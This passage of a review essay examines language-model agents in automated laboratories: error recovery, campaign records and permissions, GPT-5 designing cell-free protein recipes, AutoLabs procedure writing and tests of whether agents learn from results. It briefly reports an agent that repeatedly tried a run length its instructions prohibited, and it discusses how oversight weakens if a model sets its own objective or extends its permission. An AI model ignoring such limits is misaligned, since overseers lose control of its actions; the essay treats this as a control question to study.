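*When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,403 errors that language-model agents made while using desktop programs and websites, with nobody stepping in to repair them. The agents corrected 54.8 per cent of the desktop errors and 32.8 per cent of the web errors themselves. Half of these recoveries took no more than two steps on the desktop or three on the web, but the slowest took 78. Claude 3.7 Sonnet recovered from 45.6 per cent of its desktop errors and the later Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 65.9 per cent, so the models of late 2026 may well do better.

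Partial recovery from errors was of little use. Agents that recovered from all their errors completed 60.0 per cent of their tasks. Those that recovered from only some completed 18.0 per cent, slightly less than the 20.6 per cent for agents that recovered from none. Part of the gap between full recovery and the rest may reflect harder tasks, which are likely to cause both unresolved errors and failure.

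The percentages do not apply to a laboratory bench, because the agent in these tests could always try again after a failed attempt. Targeted repair probably still has an advantage at the bench, and that advantage may well be larger. If there is only enough sample for one more try, the relevant figures are those for a single attempt. Babu and Agrawal recommend stronger checks, and possibly human confirmation, before a system repeats any action it cannot reverse.

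Duan and colleagues' argument for giving an agent a few more steps to correct itself is much weaker in a laboratory, where two wrong transfers can contaminate a plate. Two wrong clicks in a browser usually waste only a few seconds. Silent failures are also a familiar problem in laboratories, and the 9 p.m. move was one. The software detected it five hours later, and only because another step needed the plate.

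### When recovery depends on what the step was for

Software can return a rack to its slot or free a jammed arm without knowing why the step was in the workflow, because the right repair is the same for any experiment. The step's purpose matters when the software cannot restore the earlier state exactly and has to accept a substitute.

BioProAgent corrected code that would have run a centrifuge for 15 minutes at 25,000 times the force of gravity, when the rotor's limit was 15,000. It lowered the force to 15,000 and left the time unchanged. This protects the rotor and met Liu and colleagues' criterion for success, which required only that no serious violation remain. But how far particles settle depends roughly on force multiplied by time, so the sample would need about 25 minutes at the lower force to settle as far. Whether 15 minutes is still enough depends on what is being separated.

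The same problem arises once the arm has found the missing plate. The arm needs only the plate's location to fetch it, but the samples have been out of the refrigerator for five hours. The result may still be usable if the plate reader will measure how much protein each well contains. But if it will measure how active the enzymes are after cold storage, the result will be misleading, and the software should discard the plate or mark its data as suspect. The camera image and the barcode don't show which measurement is planned.

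People can often turn an experiment's purpose into a rule before the run. Given the rule "Discard any enzyme plate that has been warm for more than an hour", a state machine can make the right decision without representing what the experiment is for. A component that represents the purpose is needed only when a fault falls outside the rules or two rules conflict. For example, if the warm plate also holds the control samples for three other plates, discarding it would spoil all four, so something has to judge whether the controls are still good enough.

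A language model called only for that repair can make this judgement if it is told what the measurement is for, what would invalidate it, how much sample remains and which equipment it must not touch. It can then compare reading the plate now, using a duplicate from the freezer, and skipping the measurement. The model is goal-directed during the repair, because its choice should change if it is told that these enzymes are stable at room temperature. A retry loop is not goal-directed, because it would keep pushing at a jammed rack until it reached its limit, even if each push made the jam worse. The model's task ends when the run resumes, and a fresh copy can handle the next fault.

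One could object that a repair can affect the rest of the campaign. Using the duplicate tonight may take the sample that Thursday's experiment needs. A model that sees one fault at a time might also return the same rack to its slot every night for a week without anyone investigating why it keeps moving. Some evidence suggests that experience helps. In Duan and colleagues' data, agents that had already recovered from one error recovered from 76.0 per cent of later errors of the same type, compared with 47.5 per cent of later errors of other types.

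In both cases the model lacks information. A stock list that shows reserved samples would protect Thursday's experiment, and a log of past faults would let any copy of the model that read it identify the rack that keeps shifting. A goal supplied for one episode is therefore enough for most repairs if the instructions include the wider limits of the campaign. It is not enough if the workflow lists only "read plate at 2 a.m." and nobody has recorded why, because the model would have to guess the reason. It would be safer to halt and wake the student, who may know what the plate was for or whom to ask.

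The repair also has to be recorded in the data. Without a note of the five warm hours, the experiment chooser would attribute the low activity to the recipe, just as camera faults misled the optimiser in the droplet campaign.

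## Where is the memory of a long campaign kept?

A note that a plate sat warm for five hours helps only if something reads it before choosing the next experiment, and by then the program or model that wrote it may have stopped running. A long campaign depends on many such notes, as well as on its results, limits and objective. Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, describe a system at the University of Toronto that keeps almost all of this outside the language model. (They are not the Liu and colleagues who built BioProAgent.)

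### A program that wakes the model

The Toronto team wanted to know which oxidant best converts p-toluidine, a simple aromatic compound, into an azo dye. The model proposed a set of reactions. Chemists reviewed it and filled 28 wells by hand, with six oxidant systems at four doses each and four controls. After the reactions finished, the model's job was to choose which well to measure next with a liquid chromatograph joined to a mass spectrometer, and to interpret the results.

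Each cycle has four steps.

1. When the instrument finishes a well, its computer uploads the data to a database.
2. A watcher, which is a simple background program, checks the database at intervals. When it finds a new result, it copies the file into the project's workspace, updates a well-by-well ledger and sends the model a message.
3. The message starts a new turn. The model reads the objective, the ledger and the remaining budget, then analyses the new file and records the result.
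4. The model picks another well, asks to repeat one, or ends the campaign. Other software checks the request and adds it to the instrument's queue.

The message lists the finished wells and includes an instruction to continue the campaign, but it doesn't include the objective, which the model has to look up.

The model does nothing between turns. Each turn starts from the saved record rather than the earlier conversation, so the loop can survive a software restart. A researcher can even clear the chat, which resets the model's session, without losing the ledger's record of the campaign. This kind of recovery doesn't require a language model. *Four conditions for composing plugin-based agents without a host agents* (2026) gives the example of Temporal, workflow software that logs every step and recovers by replaying the log.

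A watcher that wakes a model cannot prevent it from finishing too early, so some systems add a program that does. In *LLM Agents for Knowledge Discovery in Atomic Layer Processing* (2025), a model studying a simulated reactor did not use all its time, so a simple program kept prompting it to continue until 90 per cent of the time had passed. *ATTUNE* (2026) describes a system for speeding up the training of language models. The system blocks the model running the campaign from ending its turn until the campaign has used up its budget or recorded evidence for stopping. In both systems, a fixed rule produces persistence that an onlooker might take for determination.

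### The physical campaign and its replays

The physical campaign used 20 injections. Some wells had measurements from before the campaign, so the model measured the other 16 once each and used the remaining four injections for repeats. Of the 28 wells, 26 gave usable data. The longest period without a message from the researcher was 8 hours 27 minutes, during which the model submitted 13 wells and analysed 16 results. The model found that potassium permanganate at the highest dose gave the most dye, and a separate analysis of the same data in the manufacturer's software gave the same result.

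The model made 465 tool calls, and the software refused or deferred 12 requests. Eight of the 12 were repeats. The model tried twice to create a campaign that already existed, tried three times to queue a well that was already in the queue, and made three identical repeat calls. The other four requests came when the instrument was busy, its queue was full, or the researcher had not yet given the model permission to run it.

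A software check stopped the duplicate, although the model could have read in the record that the well was already in the queue. A written instruction informs a model but doesn't prevent it from acting against the instruction. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026) describes a research agent that ran machine-learning experiments without a check of this kind. The file it worked from explicitly prohibited one length of training run, but the agent tried that length at least six times.

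The physical campaign is a weak test of how well the model chooses experiments, because the researcher raised the budget and asked for every well. Liu and colleagues therefore replayed the data in 23 campaigns with different budgets, using a simulator in place of the instrument. The simulator returned a well's stored file only after the model had selected that well.

| Injections allowed | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 | 24 | 28 |
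|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replays that identified the best well | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 1 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 1 |
| Chance that a random selection includes it | 4% | 7% | 14% | 29% | 43% | 57% | 71% | 86% | 100% |

The model typically measured the best well at about its seventh injection, compared with an average of 14.5 for a random order. With 12 or more injections, it also ranked all six oxidant systems correctly every time.

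Random order is a weak baseline, and Liu and colleagues did not compare the model with Bayesian optimisation or a fixed schedule. The best well held the highest dose of its oxidant, so a script that measured the highest dose of each oxidant first would have reached it within six injections. But that script is chosen with the result already known, and the model was also instructed to find the best dose of every oxidant, not only the best well.

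In the single replay with a budget of 28, the model worked through the plate in order and reached the best well only at injection 21. The model reads the budget from the record at each turn, so changing that one number may have changed its whole search strategy. Liu and colleagues recommend that an expert set the budget deliberately and that the objective make clear whether speed or full coverage matters more.

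### A new session for every run

The Toronto record mainly describes what happened. *LabApprentice* (Xu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at the University of Notre Dame that mainly keeps instructions for how to do things. A language model writes programs for a robot arm that uses ordinary laboratory equipment. The arm can turn the knobs of a hot plate, for example, while a camera reads the display. Every run is a new session, and the model cannot read the records of earlier runs. It inherits only a skill store that earlier sessions wrote, which contains programs, written instructions, notes, and the positions of objects on the bench.

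One task was to pour equal amounts of water into two dishes, with an error of at most half a gram in each. The system kept no memory of earlier attempts between sessions, but it could read rules stored in previous ones. It didn't get both dishes right in any of the first three sessions. In the third, it measured about 0.8 grams of water arriving after the arm had stopped pouring, and stored a rule to stop that much short of the target. In the fourth, it read the rule and filled each dish correctly with a single pour. It did the same in the fifth and changed the margin to 1.2 grams.

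For each task, Xu and colleagues added up the time the model spent reasoning and programming and the time the arm spent moving. They also repeated one version of each task with an empty store.

| Task | First run | Last run | Saving | Empty store, against the same version with the store |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pouring to a target mass | 21 min | 9 min | 59% | 23 min against 10 |
| Heating and reweighing a beaker | 25 min | 20 min | 22% | 25 min against 20 |
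| Splitting water between two dishes | 48 min | 22 min | 54% | 79 min against 22 |
| Calibrating two conductivity cells | 20 min | 15 min | 24% | Stopped after a cell cracked |

At least 84 per cent of each saving came from less reasoning and programming. In a final four-hour task, the model combined 13 of the 14 tools in the store to make and test two conductive gels, which conducted about as well as similar gels in the literature.

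The savings are probably real, since the model had to rewrite the same programs when the store was empty. Their size is much less certain, because Xu and colleagues ran each condition only once and people corrected some of the notes in the store, but none of the programs, between runs.

### Data, procedures, objective and permission

*Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science*, a two-year roadmap that Ferreira da Silva, Abolhasani and colleagues (2026) published in July, calls for "durable agent memory". This memory should carry context, decisions and lessons across a long campaign, so that an agent doesn't have to rebuild them in its prompt. It should follow set policies, record where each item came from, and have a defined scope. The roadmap treats it as separate from the scientific data and the model's weights.

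The Toronto system meets part of this description. It limits access by project and logs every tool call with its arguments and result. But it rebuilds the context each turn, and clearing the chat also clears the model's log of its reasoning. In a later turn, the model would still find that it had repeated a well, but it might not find out why unless it had written a note at the time.

Memory is also too broad a word for what these systems store. Möller and colleagues suggest separating a campaign's objectives, constraints and evidence from passing details of its execution, because a single growing history or summary may lose something that matters weeks later. For the question of agency, it helps to distinguish four things:

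- data, meaning what happened;
- procedures, meaning how to do things;
- the objective, meaning what the campaign is for;
- permission, meaning what the system may do and until when.

Software can keep any of these without the others. An example from outside the laboratory is Épi, a mathematics system that Huang, Xu and colleagues (*Épi*, 2026) used to improve 120 published bounds and constructions. Its investigations run over many sessions, and at the end of each session the model writes a handover note with the current state and the next steps. The rule for judging success is fixed before the investigation starts, and a separate program applies it.

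| | Data | Procedures | Objective | Permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Experiment database and ledger | Instructions for each set of tools, and a list of approved instrument methods | Campaign record, which a person approves | Limits in the campaign record, a switch in the project's chat room, and checks on the instrument's computer |
| Xu and colleagues | Run records that later sessions cannot read, and some measurements in the store | Skill store, which the model writes | Task description, which people write and supply for each run | A setting that the operator turns on when starting the arm's control program |
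| Möller and colleagues | Optimiser's database and a shared workspace | Campaign program and a specialist model's notes | Campaign settings, which the operator can have changed | A service on the robot's computer, which also needs a technician to confirm the layout of the vials |
| Huang and colleagues | Files that outlast each session | Stored lessons and records of dead ends | Scoring rule, fixed before the investigation | Computing budget for each problem |

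The language model writes many of the procedures in these systems, but people set or approve the objective, and software that the model cannot alter enforces permissions. *Long-Term Memory for VLA-based Agents in Open-World Task Execution* (Huang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) describes ChemBot, a chemistry robot that keeps past conversations with experimenters from one session to the next. It lists its pending objectives on a "dashboard" that it overwrites as tasks finish, so the objectives are less durable than the conversations.

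The four also go out of date differently. A measurement stays a true record of what the instrument read, but a procedure can become wrong when someone updates the software. *Magnolia* (Jiang, Navet and colleagues, 2026) tested a memory for computational chemistry. A model passed all ten checks on setting up a docking calculation, which predicts how molecules fit together, when it had the memory, and between one and four when it didn't. In Magnolia, a model can propose a rule for use across projects, but only a person can approve it. The rule then stays in force until a person revises or retires it, even if it concerns an old version of a program.

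Permission can also stay in effect after the reason for it has passed. The Toronto researcher's approval covered a fixed number of injections, so it would have expired on its own, but the switch in the project's chat room stays on until somebody turns it off.

### Is the whole laboratory the agent?

Dividing a laboratory into a database, a watcher and a series of short model turns may only hide the agent. A model that reads the same objective at the start of each turn is part of a larger system that keeps a goal throughout the campaign. People are similar, since a chemist also relies on a notebook and sleeps between experiments. Kenton and colleagues also allow an agent's boundary to be drawn widely, as they did for the thermostat and its designers.

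Some evidence supports this view. The Toronto system worked towards one result for more than eight hours without instructions from anyone. The Notre Dame system failed at a task three times and then succeeded with a better method, which looks very much like finding new means when the old ones fail. The background section's three questions apply to the whole laboratory as well as to a single component.

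The Toronto system would act differently if its actions had different effects. When an injection from one well gave a poor signal, it measured that well again. The laboratory as a whole is therefore goal-directed, and most of this comes from the language model, because the watcher would send the same message whatever the result was.

In Toronto, the model's possible actions on the instrument were listed in advance. It could choose among 28 wells, with one method and one injection volume. Its interpretations were less restricted. For example, it detected that an impurity was inflating some of the weakest signals, and reported those results as upper limits. The Notre Dame model had more freedom to act, and wrote a new program for gripping a beaker when the spout faced the other way. Neither system could decide that its task was not worth doing and take up another. A laboratory can do that only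 if the people are counted as part of it.

The Toronto campaign would carry on almost unchanged if it were restarted from the stored record. A new server with fresh copies of the watcher and the model could take over, so the campaign's lasting memory is in that record. The new copy of the model might pick a different well, but so might the old one. A different model might choose quite differently, which is one reason the roadmap warns against silently replacing a model in a running workflow.

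The comparison with the chemist fails when the record is lost or altered. If the Toronto campaign record disappeared, the software would block further injections under that campaign, and a person would have to approve a new one. A chemist would try to reconstruct a lost notebook, but the software would not. If someone changed the stored objective to finding the worst oxidant, the system would probably search for it on the next turn, whereas a chemist who found that change in the notebook would ask who had made it.

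By Dennett's standard, we can reasonably treat the whole laboratory as an agent when predicting what it will do overnight. But persistent goal-directedness has to belong to a single component. In Toronto, the record preserved the goal across interruptions and the model worked out how to pursue it one turn at a time, so the long campaign did not need a component that did both.

This division makes the laboratory easier to control. People can redirect it by changing the objective and pause it by stopping the watcher. The Toronto emergency stop halts the watcher and rejects new injections, although Liu and colleagues did not use it during the physical campaign.

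The division would weaken if the model could set its own objective, schedule its own next turn or extend its own permission. The Toronto model can draft the limits of a campaign but cannot approve them. Épi's handover notes go a little further, because the model uses them in each session to propose next steps that a later session may follow. Those steps are small goals that no person set, although they still serve a fixed scoring rule. If a model could also rewrite that rule for later sessions, the objective could drift even if no single session held a lasting goal.

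## What does a language model add when it designs the experiments?

In the Toronto campaign, the model chose among 28 wells that chemists had already filled. A language model can also decide what goes into the wells. *Autonomous chemical research with large language models* (Boiko, MacKnight and colleagues, 2023) describes Coscientist, a system in which GPT-4 planned the work using four commands: search the web, run Python code, look up equipment manuals, and run an experiment. The researchers asked it to carry out two standard reactions that join carbon atoms. It found typical conditions online, picked reagents from those on the robot's deck, calculated the volumes and wrote the robot's program. The first version had the wrong name for a heater command, so the model checked the manual and corrected it. Both reactions gave the intended products, though people had to move the plates by hand.

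### GPT-5 and the cost of a protein

In February 2026, the AI company OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, which runs a robotic laboratory in Boston that clients can use remotely, reported a far larger campaign. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues describe how GPT-5 designed mixtures for cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins in a mixture of DNA, chemicals and lysate (the contents of broken-up cells) instead of in living cells. The test protein glows green, so it is easy to measure.

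The objective was to lower the cost per gram of protein:

$$\text{cost per gram}=\frac{\text{cost of one litre of mixture}}{\text{titre}}$$

The titre is the grams of protein that a litre of the mixture makes. A recipe can lower the cost per gram by using cheaper ingredients or by making more protein. The best earlier recipe, from Michael Jewett's laboratory, cost $1,676 per litre and made 2.4 grams per litre, so each gram cost $698. The best new recipe cost $422 per gram, 40 per cent less, and its titre was 27 per cent higher, at 3.04 grams per litre.

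Each plate went through the same steps.

1. GPT-5 wrote a design file for a plate with 384 wells. The file listed 78 recipes, each repeated in four wells. The remaining wells held controls and known amounts of the protein.
2. A schema checked the file. A schema is a formal description of what a valid file must contain, and this one used Pydantic, a Python library for validating data. It checked the layout, the controls and the number of repeats, and compared each reagent and volume with the stock list and the permitted amounts.
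3. Software converted the valid file into a run of an existing protocol in Catalyst, Ginkgo's orchestrator.
4. Robots filled each reaction well with 20 microlitres in total. Every well got the same 2 microlitres of buffer mixture, 2 of DNA and 5 of lysate. GPT-5's recipe determined the other 11.
5. The plate usually stayed at 30 °C for 20 hours, or up to 30 when the laboratory was busy.
6. A plate reader measured the green light. Software converted the readings into titres and returned them to GPT-5, which analysed them, wrote a notebook entry and designed more plates.

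According to Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology*, GPT-5 took about an hour to analyse a set of results and propose new experiments.

Only two of the 480 plates in the main campaign had fundamental design flaws. In one, GPT-5 changed the fixed volume of buffer to make room for more reagents, so the wells held more than 20 microlitres. The team then added a rule to the schema to prevent this. OpenAI's Joy Jiao, apparently describing the same incident, told Scientific American that the model had set the amount of water to a negative number, and that staff ran the plate anyway with a slightly larger volume. In the other plate, GPT-5's code converted nanolitres to microlitres by dividing by a million instead of a thousand. Every well contained only glucose and ribose, and none made any protein.

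The model and the schema together had an error rate of two in 480. The team had GPT-5 generate twice as many designs as needed for each round, because some would fail the check. The glucose plate also shows that a schema can check whether the robots are able to make a mixture, but not whether the mixture is worth making.

### Six rounds and two sets of totals

The campaign had six rounds, which Smith and colleagues number from 0 to 5.

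| Round | Plates | Distinct recipes | How the team picked among valid designs | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 146 | 7,502 | Score from another language model | GPT-5 started with no results or example recipes |
| 1 | 32 | 1,656 | Score from another language model | Results from round 0 |
| 2 | 64 | 3,586 | Score from another language model | Some reagents that GPT-5 had suggested |
| 3 | 48 | 3,211 | At random | Web access, analysis tools, a preprint, more data, better DNA and better lysate |
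| 4 | 62 | 4,244 | At random | Results from round 3 |
| 5 | 128 | 7,809 | Score against a rubric written by experts | Results from round 4 |

The plates from the six rounds add up to 480. Smith and colleagues report 29,527 distinct recipes, although their figures for the separate rounds add up to 28,008. They also report over 580 plates and 36,000 recipes for everything they ran in six months. These larger totals presumably include plates from outside the six rounds, but they do not itemise these plates in the main text. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) attributes the larger totals to the six rounds. The count of two flawed plates is out of the 480.

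### What GPT-5 decided

Ginkgo's staff wrote every Catalyst protocol because Smith and colleagues wanted GPT-5 to explore the biochemistry instead of debugging robot code. People also chose the problem, the test protein and the number to minimise. Ginkgo's founders told Michigan Public that humans still have to provide the right questions and constraints (*Scientists in 'autonomous laboratories' are starting to outsource work to robots*, 2026).

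Within those limits, GPT-5 chose the reagents and their amounts. An optimiser could have done this too, but GPT-5 also proposed ingredients that were not on the list. In its notebook entries, it identified nucleoside triphosphates, the building blocks of RNA, as a major expense. It suggested replacing them with nucleoside monophosphates, cheaper relatives that the mixture can convert into triphosphates. It made this suggestion before the team gave it the preprint from Jewett's laboratory, in which the same substitution was central to the savings.

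GPT-5 proposed more than 20 additional reagents, several of which appear in the best recipes. In *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark*, Buntz (2026) considers the monophosphate proposal among the strongest evidence that the model did more than a sophisticated search over settings. The proposal is good evidence that GPT-5 brought relevant biochemical knowledge to the campaign, but weaker evidence of discovery, because GPT-5 may have learned about similar substitutions from older papers in its training data.

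Scoring the designs seems to have mattered much less. In rounds 0 to 2, a second language model, told to act as a principal investigator, criticised and scored each design. Some of the best recipes came from low-scoring designs, and costs continued to fall in rounds 3 and 4, when the team picked valid designs at random. So any skill GPT-5 contributed was already in the designs, and the campaign did not depend on a supervisor that could recognise the good ones.

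### How much of the saving came from GPT-5?

The largest improvement came in round 3, when the team changed many things at once. GPT-5 gained access to the internet, a computer, data analysis software and the preprint describing the recipe to beat. It was also given raw fluorescence readings, reagent lot numbers, liquid-handling errors and actual incubation times. Ginkgo's staff also switched to a different DNA design and improved how they prepared the lysate.

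No round tested these changes separately, so nobody knows how much each contributed. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* makes the same point about the better DNA and lysate. According to Buntz, Jewett told Nature that the new recipe was "broadly similar" to his own and that it was difficult to know how much his laboratory's published work had helped GPT-5. Jewett still called the result "a pretty big deal" in Scientific American.

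Published prices suggest that most of the saving per litre came from using less lysate and DNA, the two amounts that GPT-5 could not change in the standard protocol. Lysate and DNA made up more than 90 per cent of the cost of the earlier recipe, and Ginkgo's standard protocol used a sixth less lysate and about two-fifths less DNA. At $422 per gram and 3.04 grams per litre, the new mixture costs about $1,283 per litre, $393 less than the old one. If the reagent cost that Smith and colleagues give ($26 per gram, down from $60) is for the same recipe, cheaper reagents account for only about $64 of this difference, and the smaller amounts of lysate and DNA account for the rest. GPT-5 still had to find mixtures that made plenty of protein with these smaller amounts, but the improved lysate and DNA may have made this easier.

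The comparison with the earlier recipe is also indirect, because Smith and colleagues used its published figures, which don't show how well it would have done with Ginkgo's improved materials. The $422 figure comes from 2-millilitre tubes that staff filled by hand after the automated screening. Tubes let in more oxygen than plates, which raises the titre. In the 384-well plates that GPT-5 was designing for, the $422 recipe made only 0.29 grams per litre, against an estimated 0.25 for the earlier one. Another of the new recipes made 0.72 grams per litre in plates and cost $430 per gram in tubes, but its titre varied widely between repeats, with a standard deviation of 0.38.

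Round 4 is the clearest evidence that GPT-5 improved its designs, because the approach was similar to round 3 and the recipes became cheaper and more productive. But the best recipe in a round is the best of several thousand noisy results. Even a random search would tend to find better recipes as it tried more mixtures, and the campaign tested about 24 times as many as the 1,231 in the earlier study.

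Smith and colleagues did not run a Bayesian optimiser with the same reagents, lysate and number of plates, which would have shown how much GPT-5 added. Boiko and colleagues had already made such a comparison for Coscientist. GPT-4 had up to 20 attempts to find good conditions for a reaction whose yields were already recorded, and it did better than a standard Bayesian optimiser. They could not rule out that GPT-4 had seen the yields in training, though they would have expected better first guesses if it had. The result makes it plausible that GPT-5 would also beat an optimiser, at least early in a campaign, when general chemical knowledge is most useful. An optimiser might well catch up once it had tens of thousands of results to learn from.

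The best recipes may also be specific to the protein that people chose. When the team used one of them to make 12 other proteins, a standard gel test detected only six. Ginkgo's co-founder Reshma Shetty expected this. "You get what you optimize for," she told Buntz (2026) in *Ginkgo co-founder Reshma Shetty on autonomous labs, AI-designed experiments*.

### AutoLabs: models that write the procedure

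AutoLabs gives language models the job that Ginkgo kept for its staff. Researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government laboratory, built AutoLabs for Big Kahuna, a robot that mixes, heats and stirs samples. PNNL's *Agentic AI Bot Helps Scientists Speak to Robots, Speed up Experiments* (2026) explains that without AutoLabs, a scientist and an engineer can spend weeks turning an idea into steps the robot can follow.

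In *AutoLabs* (Panapitiya, Saldanha and colleagues, 2026), a user describes an experiment in ordinary English, and a supervisor model passes parts of the job to five other models. These clarify the request, calculate amounts, arrange the vials, add operations such as heating, and put the steps in order. Another model checks the result. The user chooses hardware options such as the pipette tip, and a mostly rule-based program converts the steps into the robot's file format. A person must check the instructions before the robot runs them.

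The models learn the robot's limits from written instructions rather than a formal schema. Panapitiya and colleagues say this makes the system flexible and quick to develop but does not guarantee that a procedure obeys the limits. *General-Purpose Models for the Chemical Sciences*, a 2026 review, describes a similar trade-off in laboratory control generally. Systems that translate protocols into a formal language are reliable but take a lot of work to set up, while more flexible ones often need people to step in. Ginkgo did the formal work once for a single kind of experiment and reused it for hundreds of plates. Doing that work would make less sense for a robot whose users want different experiments each week.

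AutoLabs checks its own work in two ways. In a guided check, a model goes one by one through a list of common mistakes, such as wrong units or missing delays. In an unguided check, it reviews the whole procedure for any kind of mistake, up to five times. Guided checks mainly improved the steps, and unguided checks mainly improved the amounts.

Panapitiya and colleagues tested 20 configurations on five experiments, ten times each. The configurations used either a single model or a team, and differed in whether they had calculation tools and which kind of check they used, if any. Some used only GPT-4o and others only o3-mini, which reasons at length before answering. Four of the team configurations used o3-mini for just one of the jobs.

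They scored the steps by comparing them with a procedure written by people. If the system writes *g* steps, the reference procedure has *e* steps, and *m* of them match, the score is

$$F_1=\frac{2m}{g+e}$$

For example, a 22-step procedure that matches 18 of the 20 reference steps scores 36/42, or 0.86. For the amounts, the measure is the typical error divided by the range of correct amounts.

A single o3-mini with tools and guided checks had the best average score for steps, about 0.87. A team of o3-mini models with the same tools and checks had the smallest error in amounts, about 0.03. In a preprint of the study, Panapitiya, Saldanha and colleagues (2025) name this team the best configuration overall.

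Reasoning mattered most for the arithmetic. One experiment used a 1 per cent solution of ethylene carbonate, which GPT-4o treated as the pure chemical. A 500-microlitre sample with 0.2 per cent ethylene carbonate needs 100 microlitres of the solution, but with this mistake the robot would add only 1. The o3-mini model handled the dilution correctly. Both models are old by the standards of late 2026, so newer ones would probably score higher.

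These scores measure how closely a procedure matches a reference, not whether it works. *Inside AutoLabs* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) reports that the physical robot fully executed only two of the five experiments. The most complex experiment was meant to compare reactions stopped after different times. AutoLabs planned a timer for each vial, then added a delay that made the timers useless. The specialist engineer working with the system had it remove that delay, but still missed an unnecessary delay and other mistakes in the same experiment. A check for missing delays would not catch an extra one, and recognising the problem requires knowing what the timers are for.

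### How long each goal had to last

| Job | Ginkgo and OpenAI | AutoLabs |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the aim | People | The user |
| Choosing what to mix | GPT-5 | The user, with models working out the amounts |
| Writing the robot's procedure | Ginkgo's staff | Language models |
| Checking it | The schema | Language models, then a person |
| Using results to choose the next experiment | GPT-5 | Not part of the system |

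GPT-5 had a goal while it was designing a plate. In its notebook entries, it explained its choice of reagents by their expected effect on cost and yield, though this does not prove that the results changed its designs. Once the file was finished, the goal was no longer needed. The random selection of plates in rounds 3 and 4 is good evidence of this. If GPT-5 had made a plan that depended on two particular plates, the team could easily have run one and discarded the other. Costs fell anyway, so the campaign did not rely on such plans. A fresh copy of GPT-5 could have designed the next round from the objective, the reagent list and the returned data.

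A single AutoLabs procedure can take many calls to several models, so its goal has to persist between calls. The conversation history carries the user's request from one call to the next, and the program ends the task once the steps are written and checked. Panapitiya told Rock-Torcivia that the model tended to lose track of its original instructions as a conversation grew. The team therefore split the work among several models, each of which starts every task from its own instructions. They still plan to add memory that lasts between experiments.

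In the Ginkgo campaign, missing reagents were the only problem that GPT-5 noted repeatedly but could not act on, because it had no way to order them. Many of its notebook entries included requests for new reagents. Staff eventually had it rank the requests, bought the reagents that were commercially available, and added them to the reagent list for the later rounds.

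## Do language-model agents redesign an experiment when the results call for it?

GPT-5's recipes became cheaper over six rounds, but the Ginkgo campaign could not show how much each round's results shaped the next round's designs. Hur and Lee cite an experiment that tests for this kind of influence by shuffling the results. If a model does just as well with shuffled results, it was not using the true ones.

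Gupta, Hartford and Liu (2025), in *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains*, tested BioDiscoveryAgent, a system in which a language model chooses which genes to switch off in human cells. It looks for hits, which are genes whose loss has a particular effect, such as changing how much of an immune signal the cells produce. The model chose 128 genes in each of five rounds, and software looked up the outcomes in existing data on more than 18,000 genes, so no new experiments were run. One version of the agent received the true outcomes, and another received the same outcomes randomly reassigned among the genes.

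The shuffling made almost no difference. On one dataset, Claude 3.5 Sonnet found an average of 59.4 hits with true results and 57.6 with shuffled ones. On another, it did slightly better with shuffled results, averaging 57.6 hits compared with 51.8 for true ones. Two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2 7B, showed the same pattern. On most datasets, a standard statistical method found more hits than these two models, even though its only information about the genes came from the models' internal representations. Those representations therefore contained useful information about the genes, but the models did not combine it with the results.

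### The Owkin study

Wainrib, Bodinier and colleagues at the biotechnology company Owkin repeated the test with newer models and reached a different answer in *Can AI Scientist Agents Learn from Lab-in-the-Loop Feedback?* (2026). They used public data from Cell Painting, a method that stains parts of a cell with fluorescent dyes so that software can measure thousands of features, such as the brightness of the nucleus. They counted a gene as a hit if removing it significantly changed one chosen feature. In each campaign, the agent chose from a library of about 8,000 genes, picking 100 in each of ten rounds. The team ran ten campaigns for each of ten features under eight conditions, or 800 in all.

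| What the agent received | Hits with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Hits with Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| No results | 20.1 | 20.4 |
| Shuffled results | Not tested | 18.4 |
| True results | 21.8 | 29.3 |
| True results, extra measurements and a running list of hypotheses | Not tested | 31.4 |

The figures are averages per campaign. Random selection found 11.0 hits, and a Bayesian optimiser found 19.5. Wainrib and colleagues report that feedback increased discoveries by 53.4 per cent, a figure that apparently refers to the last row of the table. For the agent that received only the results, the increase was about 44 per cent.

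Sonnet 4.6 clearly used the content of the results. When one part of a protein complex was a hit, it then tested the other parts, and it followed up false hits in the same way when the results were shuffled. On one feature, it found 43.1 hits when given the true results, 12.5 when given shuffled results and 17.0 when given no results.

The two studies differ in several ways that could explain the disagreement. Owkin's campaigns had twice as many rounds and far more repeats, and in its data related genes often had similar effects, so one hit helped predict others. Its prompt also listed the most common prefixes in the names of successful genes, so the model had fewer patterns to find on its own.

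The model probably mattered most. With the same prompts, Sonnet 4.5's gain from true results was not statistically significant. About 45 per cent of the genes it proposed were not in the library, compared with 9 per cent for Sonnet 4.6. The software replaced these genes with random ones. Wainrib and colleagues caution that the newer model may also know more biology or handle long prompts better, so the improvement has no single established cause.

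*Biology-in-the-loop* (2026), a later study of gene-editing experiments, supports both the finding and its limits. It reports that current language models do gain from results, but that a small neural network trained on 1,349 earlier experiments gains more. Its combined system uses a language model to choose the genes for the first three rounds, when general knowledge is most useful, and the trained network for the other seven.

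These agents could use results only to change the names on a list, not to redesign the experiment. They could not have chosen a different stain, questioned whether the feature was worth measuring, or repeated a doubtful result. They replanned only the settings, which an optimiser can also do.

### Local repairs in a robotic chemistry laboratory

In *Stress-testing large language model agents in a robotic chemistry laboratory*, Guo, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave agents more to redesign by having them write complete workflows for a laboratory with 45 workstations. Over 4,608 trials, only 3.3 per cent of the workflows were executable. The rate for the best system was 28.1 per cent.

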